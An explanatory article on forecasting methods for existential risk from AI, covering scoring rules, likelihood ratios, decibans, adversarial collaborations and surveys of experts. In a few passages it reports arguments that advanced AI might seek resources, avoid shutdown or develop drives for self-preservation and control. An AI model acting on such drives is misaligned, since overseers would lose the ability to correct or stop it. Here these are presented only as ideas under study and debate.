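# Weighing considerations in forecasts that cannot be tested, such as estimates of existential risk from AI

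## Untestable forecasts, considerations and weights

An untestable forecast is a probability for an event whose outcome will be known too late, or too rarely, to score the forecaster. Estimates of existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are a prominent example. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, and people who work on AI often call their own probability of one P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, notes that people mean different outcomes by "doom" and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Each estimate reflects one person's judgement of matters such as how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, and how well governments will cope.

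Published estimates vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25% for AI doom in interviews, while the paper lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. Some of this variation comes from loose wording, since few of these people were answering the same question.

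In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The median AI expert put human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months to argue and an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that debates of this kind tend to stall because people "lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

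### Why the usual scoring fails

In most fields where people forecast, the quarrel would end with a look at who has been right. Weather forecasters worked out early how to do this for probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that now bears his name. For each possible outcome, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then add the squares and average over all occasions:

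P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. In Brier's illustration, ten forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart could have done no better than to give a 30% chance of rain every time, which would have scored 0.42.

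Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge. Someone who believes that rain has probability q but announces p can expect a score of 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper scoring rule as one under which forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they believe. Brier's score is therefore proper. A long record of forecasts also makes it possible to check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Brier checked 85 forecasts this way and found that even when the forecast probability of rain was 80% or more, it rained no more than half the time.

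Both tools need outcomes, and a forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 yields at most one, generations after the forecast is made. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If there is no catastrophe, the scores will hardly differ. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the experts' 3% would score 0.0018 and the superforecasters' 0.38% would score 0.00003. The lower forecast would also score better even if 3% had been exactly right, because a 3% risk leaves a 97% chance of no catastrophe.

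In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot substitute for an outcome to check the forecast against. One of their reasons is that a good record does not carry over to very different questions. If someone with a superb record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, the record would give nobody a reason to believe it. They think extinction from AI is about as remote from the questions on which forecasters have built their records as an alien landing is from elections.

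Their other argument is statistical. It involves a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and a rival who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. The rival could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of a better Brier score than the rival. This is because the two would forecast differently on only one question in a hundred, and luck in the outcomes of the other questions outweighs the difference.

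That figure depends heavily on the set-up. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same situations. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation puts the figure nearer a hundred thousand, or nearer a thousand if every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. So a bias towards overstating the probability of rare events is harder to detect than ordinary miscalibration, though it could be detected in principle. Transfer is the harder problem, because even a thousand well-judged small probabilities about floods and bank failures would not show whether the skill extends to AI.

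A forecast can be well supported even if it cannot be tested. Nobody will ever score a probability of extinction by asteroid, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this case with AI, for which they find neither a suitable set of past events nor a trusted theory. They conclude that governments should not rely on probabilities of extinction from AI. Someone who still has to form a view, or judge someone else's, can only assess the reasons for it.

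### From considerations to a probability

A consideration is a fact, argument or analogy that bears on how likely an event is. To work out how much it matters, one starts with the prior, the probability of the event before taking the consideration into account. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. One then multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not.

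The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, has a simple example with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six has probability 1/3 with the loaded die and 1/6 with the fair one, so each six has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of loading. Any other face has probability 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, a ratio of 4/5. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect of each throw:

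odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Someone who starts at even odds that the die is loaded, then sees two sixes and a four, multiplies 1 by 2, by 2 again and by 4/5. This gives odds of 3.2 to 1, or a probability of about 76%. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid it is.

The weight of a consideration is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns multiplication of the ratios into addition. Weights in favour are positive and weights against are negative, so ratios of 2 and 1/2 cancel exactly. Alan Turing used such weights when he was breaking German ciphers in 1941, and he named a unit for them, the deciban. A weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 2 weighs about 3 decibans and a ratio of 10 weighs exactly 10. One deciban corresponds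 to a ratio of about 5/4, and Good took this to be about the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive.

Anyone can calculate the ratio for a die, but forecasters have to use judgement for the considerations that people raise about AI. They have to estimate how much more likely they would be to see a given consideration in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that will avoid it. I. J. Good, writing about courts of law, thought people would find it easier to judge the ratio as a whole than the two probabilities in it, each of which may be very small.

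### Two people and four considerations

Suppose that Ana and Ben each begin with a probability of 1% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They agree that three considerations raise this probability: developers are trying to build systems that surpass people at most tasks, nobody has a proven way to control such systems, and competition discourages delay. They also agree that the strong motives companies and governments have to respond to warning signs lower it. They disagree only about how much each of the four considerations changes the probability. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the weights are in decibans, rounded.

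| | Ana's ratio | Ana's weight | Ben's ratio | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers aim at superhuman systems | 6 | +7.8 | 1.5 | +1.8 |
| No proven method of control | 4 | +6.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Competition discourages delay | 2 | +3.0 | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| Strong motives to respond to warnings | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.3 | −5.2 |
| All four together | 24 | +13.8 | 0.594 | −2.3 |

Ana multiplies her odds of 1 to 99 by 24 and gets 24 to 99, a probability of about 19.5%. Ben multiplies the same odds by 0.594 and gets a probability of about 0.6%, below the 1% he started with. Her estimate is about 33 times his, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake or overlooked anything on the other's list.

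Each disagreement in the table is modest. The largest, over the first consideration, is a factor of 4, and the smallest is less than 2. The gap grows because the factors multiply and because Ana's ratio is higher in every row, including the row that lowers her estimate. Seven disagreements by a factor of 2, all in the same direction, would put two people's odds 128 times apart. If some went the other way, they would partly cancel.

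Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that the considerations are independent, both in a world where the catastrophe will happen and in one where it will not, so that learning one would not change the probability of another. Considerations about AI overlap (competition is one reason why developers aim so high), so multiplying their full ratios can count the same evidence twice. The common starting point of 1% also depends on what evidence it already includes. Good observed that an accused person's initial probability of guilt depends on whether one thinks of a random inhabitant of the world or of the village where the crime took place. Someone whose 1% already reflects the ambitions of AI developers has counted the evidence in the first row of the table and should not multiply by that row's ratio as well.

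Waiting for the outcome would do little to settle Ana and Ben's disagreement. Ana gives survival to 2100 a probability of 80.5% and Ben gives it 99.4%, so survival would favour Ben's estimate by a ratio of about 1.23, or less than one deciban.

### Other meanings of weight

Writers on forecasting also speak of the weight given to a person. When several people's probabilities are pooled, or combined into one by a formula, each person may count for more or less. An average in which Ben counts three times as much as Ana comes to about 5.3%. This kind of weight is a person's share of influence over the result, and it has nothing to do with any particular argument. Narayanan and Kapoor are weighting people in this sense when they write that anyone who trusts the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Their reason is that trained generalists have forecast better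 than specialists in past research, but that research concerned other questions. Hadshar writes that the accuracy of the superforecasters' long-run forecasts remains unclear, since nobody has evaluated them over such long periods.

An older usage comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where the "weight" of an argument is the total amount of relevant evidence, both favourable and unfavourable. Probability depends instead on the difference between the two. New evidence may therefore raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight, because it gives the conclusion "a more substantial basis".

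Keynes gave the example of two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but it has more weight behind it for the first. If a ball drawn from the first urn is white and is put back, the probability that the next ball is white is still one half. After the same draw from the second urn, the probability rises to about two-thirds, provided the urn is large and every proportion was equally likely to begin with.

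Two people may both put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 1%, one after finding strong considerations on each side that nearly cancel, and the other after hardly thinking about it. The second person should normally expect to revise the estimate more when something new turns up. Keynes kept probability and weight separate in his later economics too. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) cites his remark that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

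There is no agreed way to measure weight in this sense. Peden (2018) acknowledges this in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, then develops and defends a measure that the philosopher Henry Kyburg had suggested. Good, who thought this kind of weight "a crummy concept" compared with his own, suggested measuring it by adding up the weights of the separate pieces of evidence, ignoring their signs. By this measure Ana has 19.8 decibans behind her estimate and Ben has 8.2, which is odd because they have the same four pieces of evidence. The sum measures how strongly each of them reacts to the evidence more than how much evidence there is.

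Keynes was not sure that his idea had much practical use. He could think of no clear case in which a person should act differently because of the weight rather than the probability, though he saw a connection with the question of when to stop gathering evidence. Good's answer was to compare the expected gain from further evidence with the resources needed to get it, as a judge does, openly or not, when deciding that the court has heard enough.

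## Checking whether a disagreement is about relevance or weight

Ana and Ben's disagreement was easy to locate because only their weights differed. Most disagreements about AI risk are harder to locate because people may differ in several ways. They may be estimating different events, such as human extinction and a permanent loss of human control. One of them may not know of a consideration that the other relies on. They may both know of it but disagree about whether it applies to AI, or agree that it applies but disagree about how much it counts. They may also have started from different probabilities.

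It helps to know which of these is causing the disagreement, because the remedies differ. Better wording clears up confusion over definitions, and an explanation may be enough for someone who hasn't heard an argument before. Neither helps much when two people fully understand each other but give the same argument different weight.

In the simple likelihood-ratio model, relevance is a special case of weight, because someone who thinks a consideration does not apply gives it a ratio of 1. Someone who has never heard of the consideration also behaves as if its ratio were 1. Their entries in a table of ratios would be identical, so the two people need to discuss the consideration before they calculate.

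### Swapping weights one at a time

Two people who want to find the source of their disagreement can first write down the event they are forecasting, with a definition and a date. Each then restates the other's case until the other accepts the summary, which brings out anything either had missed or misunderstood. Next, they merge their considerations into one list. Each gives a starting probability for the event and a likelihood ratio for every item on the list, including those only the other person raised.

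In the last step, Ana replaces her weights with Ben's one at a time. She uses his ratio for one consideration, recalculates her estimate, and then does the same for the next, until her estimate matches his.

| Ratio Ana takes over from Ben | Her estimate afterwards | Share of the gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 19.5% | |
| Developers aim at superhuman systems | 5.7% | 37% |
| No proven method of control | 1.8% | 33% |
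| Competition discourages delay | 1.0% | 16% |
| Strong motives to respond to warnings | 0.6% | 14% |

Ana's final odds are about 40 times Ben's, a gap of 16.1 decibans. The factor of 4 between their ratios for the first consideration accounts for 6.0 decibans, or about 37% of the gap. The first two considerations together account for 70%, so Ana and Ben have most to gain from discussing those, even if they find competition more interesting.

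In percentage points, the answer would depend on the order of the swaps. The first consideration would account for 13.8 of the 18.9 points between the two estimates if Ana swapped it first, but only 1.7 if she swapped it last. In log-odds, it accounts for 37% of the difference in either order.

A difference in starting points gets its own row. If Ben had started at 0.1% instead of 1%, he would have ended at about 0.06%, and the starting points would have accounted for 38% of a wider gap. If he had been more worried than the other forecaster about one consideration, its share would have been negative and the other shares would have added up to more than 100%. When considerations overlap, as competition and the developers' ambitions do, the shares again depend on the order in which the considerations are taken, and the pair can work through several orders and average the results.

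The method also works only if people derived their estimates from the ratios they swap. If someone settles on 20% first and then fills in ratios that multiply to 20%, the table won't explain why they chose 20%.

### An eight-week attempt to find the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the conversational part of this procedure with 22 people in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out what would change their minds. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

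The organisers deliberately chose participants who disagreed. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The labels are rough, since one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

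The sceptics began by reading about AI risk, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*. The two sides then argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

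The median sceptic's probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between them narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds. The discussion accounts for only part of that change, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously, which had little to do with the project. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only that March. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who had made a typing error.

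The sceptics also disagreed among themselves. Their final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, while the medians of the two groups differed by a factor of about 170.

Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations elsewhere also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some gained a clearer idea of when each side's theory held, which a single probability would not show.

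Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible explanations for the gap: the participants had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they held different views of the world that went well beyond AI. Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little, since even the best question the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

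### The event and the deadline

Both groups forecast the same event. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which annual world output stayed below $1 trillion, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. Loose wording therefore cannot explain their disagreement, but the choice of event greatly affected how far apart they seemed.

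The organisers also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic 1%. This gap is wider than the one for existential catastrophe in percentage points but much narrower in odds, a factor of about 47 compared with 208 for the final forecasts of existential catastrophe. Some of the sceptics' confidence that AI would not cause existential catastrophe came from expecting survivors. They thought people in remote places would be hard to kill, or that society would respond to an extreme disaster in time to save something.

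The gap was much smaller when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, AI systems with unintended goals causing the loss of half the human population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability of at least one of these outcomes was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so the odds differed by a factor of about 1.6.

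Because this question changed both the period and the outcomes, the two medians do not show how much each change narrowed the gap. A rough calculation suggests that both mattered. A sceptic who spread 30% evenly over a thousand years would assign a little over 2% to the years before 2100, which is nearly twenty times the group's median for existential catastrophe. Either the sceptics expected most of the danger to come later than an even spread implies, or many of the outcomes they counted fell short of an existential catastrophe.

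Other answers suggest that the groups disagreed about timing. Both thought AI would very likely outdo humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

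Outside a project like this one, people choose their own wording, which can greatly change the figure they give. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study had views close to the concerned group's, but put extinction at perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI. Someone who heard only that reader's figure for extinction could easily think the reader disagreed with the group, when they had defined the outcome differently.

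### People who have not met the arguments

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never taken in the case for AI risk. The 2023 project gave them more time to do so, then asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups described the sceptics' case in similar terms, saying that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably find ways to control AI.

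They also agreed on most of the case for concern. Both mentioned fast progress, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, incentives for developers to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

The match was imperfect. The sceptics were much more likely to name precaution, the idea that even an unlikely disaster may deserve attention, as one of the best arguments for concern. They also argued that 2100 was too soon for an AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. None of Rosenberg and colleagues' headings for the concerned side's summaries is about timing, even though the two groups gave very different dates for AI taking over from humans. A few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues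 reasonably conclude that they have moderate evidence against misunderstanding being the main cause of the disagreement. A stricter test would be to have outsiders guess which side had written each summary.

These people had agreed to spend weeks on the question. Among AI experts in general, unfamiliarity is common. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, about what they knew and believed. The paper's two figures for instrumental convergence are easy to misread, since the abstract reports that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it, while a table lists 63% as unfamiliar with it.

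The experts answered on a five-step scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well. The 21% chose one of the last two answers and the 63% chose one of the first two, so the remaining 16% knew a little. The abstract's wording is wrong, because at least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence. The true figure is higher, since some of the 63% had heard of it without knowing what it was.

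Experts who knew the concept better were less inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. It also doesn't show that knowledge causes concern, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship. Some experts must also have accepted much of the argument without knowing its name, since just over half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

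Field also assigned each expert at random to read one of four short texts. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. The experts' views moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings made a difference. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment for someone with years of experience.

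A longer event did change newcomers' estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard University, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about such arguments before, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. But the audience had chosen to come, Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and some people may have felt that they ought to sound more worried afterwards.

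Two of their other results limit how much unfamiliarity can explain. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject gave estimates no higher than people who knew less, unlike in Field's survey, where the two were correlated. The average estimate also rose only slightly after the talk, from 50.5% to 56.9%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, or roughly one deciban. By comparison, the medians in the adversarial collaboration ended about 23 decibans apart. People who had never heard any of the arguments might move further, but only one of the 89 had heard none of them.

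### Disputes about whether an argument applies

Field's respondents fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk. The other saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. This looks more like a dispute about relevance than about weight. Instrumental convergence is an argument about things that have goals, so someone who thinks AI will never have goals can accept the whole argument and still give it a ratio of 1.

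Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such points of conflict in a much larger set of arguments, taken from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews that often cover AI. They used large language models to extract each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI and the premises behind them. Two models worked separately and a third reconciled their results. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed, then labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

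The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared the arguments for each optimistic conclusion with those for each pessimistic one, looking for claims that could not both be true. Pairs from the same speaker were left out. Koçak and colleagues count such a conflict as a root disagreement if it would remain after the speakers had settled all their other conflicts. The table gives the average share of each type within a pair.

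| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of the premises, while current facts have a share of the root disagreements about half as large as their share of the premises. The method does not produce this pattern for every subject. In the podcast's debate about AI companions, forecasts were no more contentious than their share of the premises would suggest. Value judgements and definitions were, but the debate was too small for the difference to be statistically reliable.

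The shortage of factual disputes is not very surprising, because speakers often cite facts that they expect everyone to accept. Sorting disagreements into types also takes judgement, as one of the paper's examples shows. Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible, argued that an existential risk allows no second chance. The models labelled this a factual disagreement, but both statements could be true. The two men disagree about whether the history of countermeasures is much of a guide to a danger that would leave no time to learn from mistakes.

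Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This supports the accuracy of the extraction, but the disagreement labels depend on the models' classifications.

More importantly, the models recorded incompatible claims and did not measure how much any claim moved anyone's estimate. Ana and Ben accept the same four statements, so this method would find no conflict in their list, although their odds differ by a factor of 40. It would find one only if they explained their ratios and the explanations conflicted, for example if Ana thinks competition will lead developers to skip safety tests and Ben thinks it will not. Causal claims like these are often why people weigh a consideration differently, but they can equally be why someone thinks it does not apply.

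### Starting points and trust in theory

Two people who agreed on every causal claim could still disagree if they had started from different probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes a related theorem by Robert Aumann. If two perfectly rational people have the same prior, and their rationality and final probabilities are common knowledge between them, then their final probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The paper also notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. If two careful people still disagree after eight weeks of sincere argument, different priors are one possible explanation, but they may instead not trust each other's reasoning as much as the theorem requires.

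Rosenberg and colleagues found signs that the two groups had different priors. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely from the outset. The concerned group started from the history of other species, which have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived. For example, large mammals died out on most continents when humans spread across the world. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct in this way, so evidence can sometimes change a prior.

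It can be hard to separate a person's prior from the weight they give to the evidence. Someone might start from the slow pace of history and treat the fate of the mammals as evidence, or do the reverse. Two people who want to compare weights should therefore first agree on a starting point, even if neither would have chosen it alone.

The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously. The institute does not know whether this difference appears in debates about other subjects, or whether either attitude goes with more accurate forecasts.

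A single difference of this kind can affect many weights at once. Suppose Ben thinks each of the three arguments that worry Ana has a one in ten chance of being sound and otherwise carries no weight. On the simplest assumptions, her ratio of 6 for the first consideration would shrink to 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, which is the ratio he gave it. Her ratios of 4 and 2 would shrink to 1.3 and 1.1, close to his 1.2 and 1.1. Those three rows make up 86% of the gap between Ana and Ben. One doubt about a style of reasoning could explain all three differences, even though the rows cover separate topics (developers, control and competition). If so, Ana and Ben would do better to discuss that doubt than to go through the rows one by one.

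The studies suggest that informed opponents are not mainly confused about each other's arguments or arguing over current facts, but it is too simple to conclude that disagreement about AI risk is mostly about weight. Field's respondents rated statements and the podcast study sorted claims into types, and neither kind of data yields a likelihood ratio. Rosenberg and colleagues came closest by asking participants how likely an existential catastrophe would be if each of 33 possible developments happened by 2030. Weights can be calculated from the answers, but they apply to events that might happen, not to the existing arguments the participants already disagreed about. The samples were also atypical. The institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and only about one in ten of the experts Field wrote to replied. Unfamiliarity with the arguments could matter much more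 among AI researchers who have never looked closely at them than it did among people who had spent eight weeks on them.

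## Listing considerations and weighting them one by one

Ana and Ben started with a list of four considerations. Anyone making an estimate from scratch has to write the list first, and how they divide the considerations into separate items can affect the estimate as much as the weights do.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a useful example of a list of considerations. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, published it in 2024 with counterarguments to each argument. The table shows each argument with one of its counterarguments.

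| Argument | Main claim | A counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and will be able to achieve them | Greater competence may not beat every other form of power |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way | Human dominance may owe more to culture than to individual intelligence |
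| Loss of control via inferiority | People will leave most decisions to AI systems that make them better | People already use far superior software without losing power to it |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to steer them | AI may also speed up human participation |
| Human non-alignment | People with much more power may choose futures that others would find catastrophic | This applies to anything that gives people power |
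| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and widen access to them | A dangerous technology can exist without anyone being likely to use it |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the mechanisms inside AI systems, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | People have long used and improved biological products without fully understanding them |
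| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify kinds of competition that leave everyone worse off | AI could affect the world's many competitive situations in either direction |
| Large impacts | Very large changes bring large risks | Electricity production has large effects too, and nobody considers it an existential risk |
| Expert opinion | The median member of relevant expert groups often gives a probability of 0.4% to 5% | None of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead |

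These items differ in kind. Some describe a route to catastrophe, while "large impacts" is a general rule that would apply to many technologies, and "expert opinion" is a report of what other people concluded. A forecaster can enter a counterargument as a separate row with a negative weight, or use it to reduce the weight of the argument it answers, but doing both would count it twice.

AI Impacts asked readers whether they found each argument compelling. One reader wanted it to ask instead how likely they would think an existential catastrophe was if this were the only argument they had seen. Another replied that the answers should at least be in odds, because the same evidence changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.5%. The first reader doubted that asking for likelihood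 ratios would work, since the arguments are not independent.

That doubt is justified, but it applies equally to the first reader's own question. Someone who starts at 1% and says that an argument alone would take them to 10% has implicitly given it a ratio of 11. Anyone combining ten such answers still has to account for the overlap between them. The question also mixes the starting point with the weight, so two readers who both say 10% may have been moved by very different amounts.

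### How the division of a list changes the answer

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how much people's estimates depend on how a problem is divided up. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start, and participants estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch.

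*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that one group of students, who saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", put 7.8% of failures in the last branch. A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Failures from those causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8%. It only doubled, and the students attributed the rest to the three remaining named branches.

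Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors of this kind, though they still did not adjust fully. In a second experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Leaving causes off a list can therefore lower the estimated total probability as well as distort the shares assigned to each cause.

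Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch of a fault tree more important when it was split into two, but that adding detail to the tree made little difference.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered an explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems at that moment. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is then:

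P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s(H) and s(A) are the support for descriptions H and A. Spelling out the possibilities a description contains, called unpacking, generally increases its support. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, participants put the probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the components separately, giving 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

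An invented example shows how this could change an estimate of AI risk. If "catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has 9, the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. Suppose that spelling out several routes to catastrophe raises its support to 1.5. The probability becomes 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. Suppose instead that spelling out several ways to avoid catastrophe raises the support for "no catastrophe" by half, to 13.5. The probability then falls to 1/14.5, or about 7%. In either case, the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI unless one of the possibilities had not occurred to them before.

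Experts show the same effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", giving the last category 50% on average. The other half were given three more diagnoses by name, and their total for those three and "none of the above" was 69%. Their average probability for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

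Forgetting could explain that result, because the longer list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked. It cannot explain the result of a second experiment, in which 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack. He could die in hospital, die later within a year, live for one to ten years, or live for more than ten. Every physician knew that survival times vary and that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. The average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

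The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students put the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another put his chance of dying during it at 21%, for a total of 99%. So people overestimate possibilities that someone has spelled out, compared with those that remain lumped together, rather than simply overestimating whatever they are asked about.

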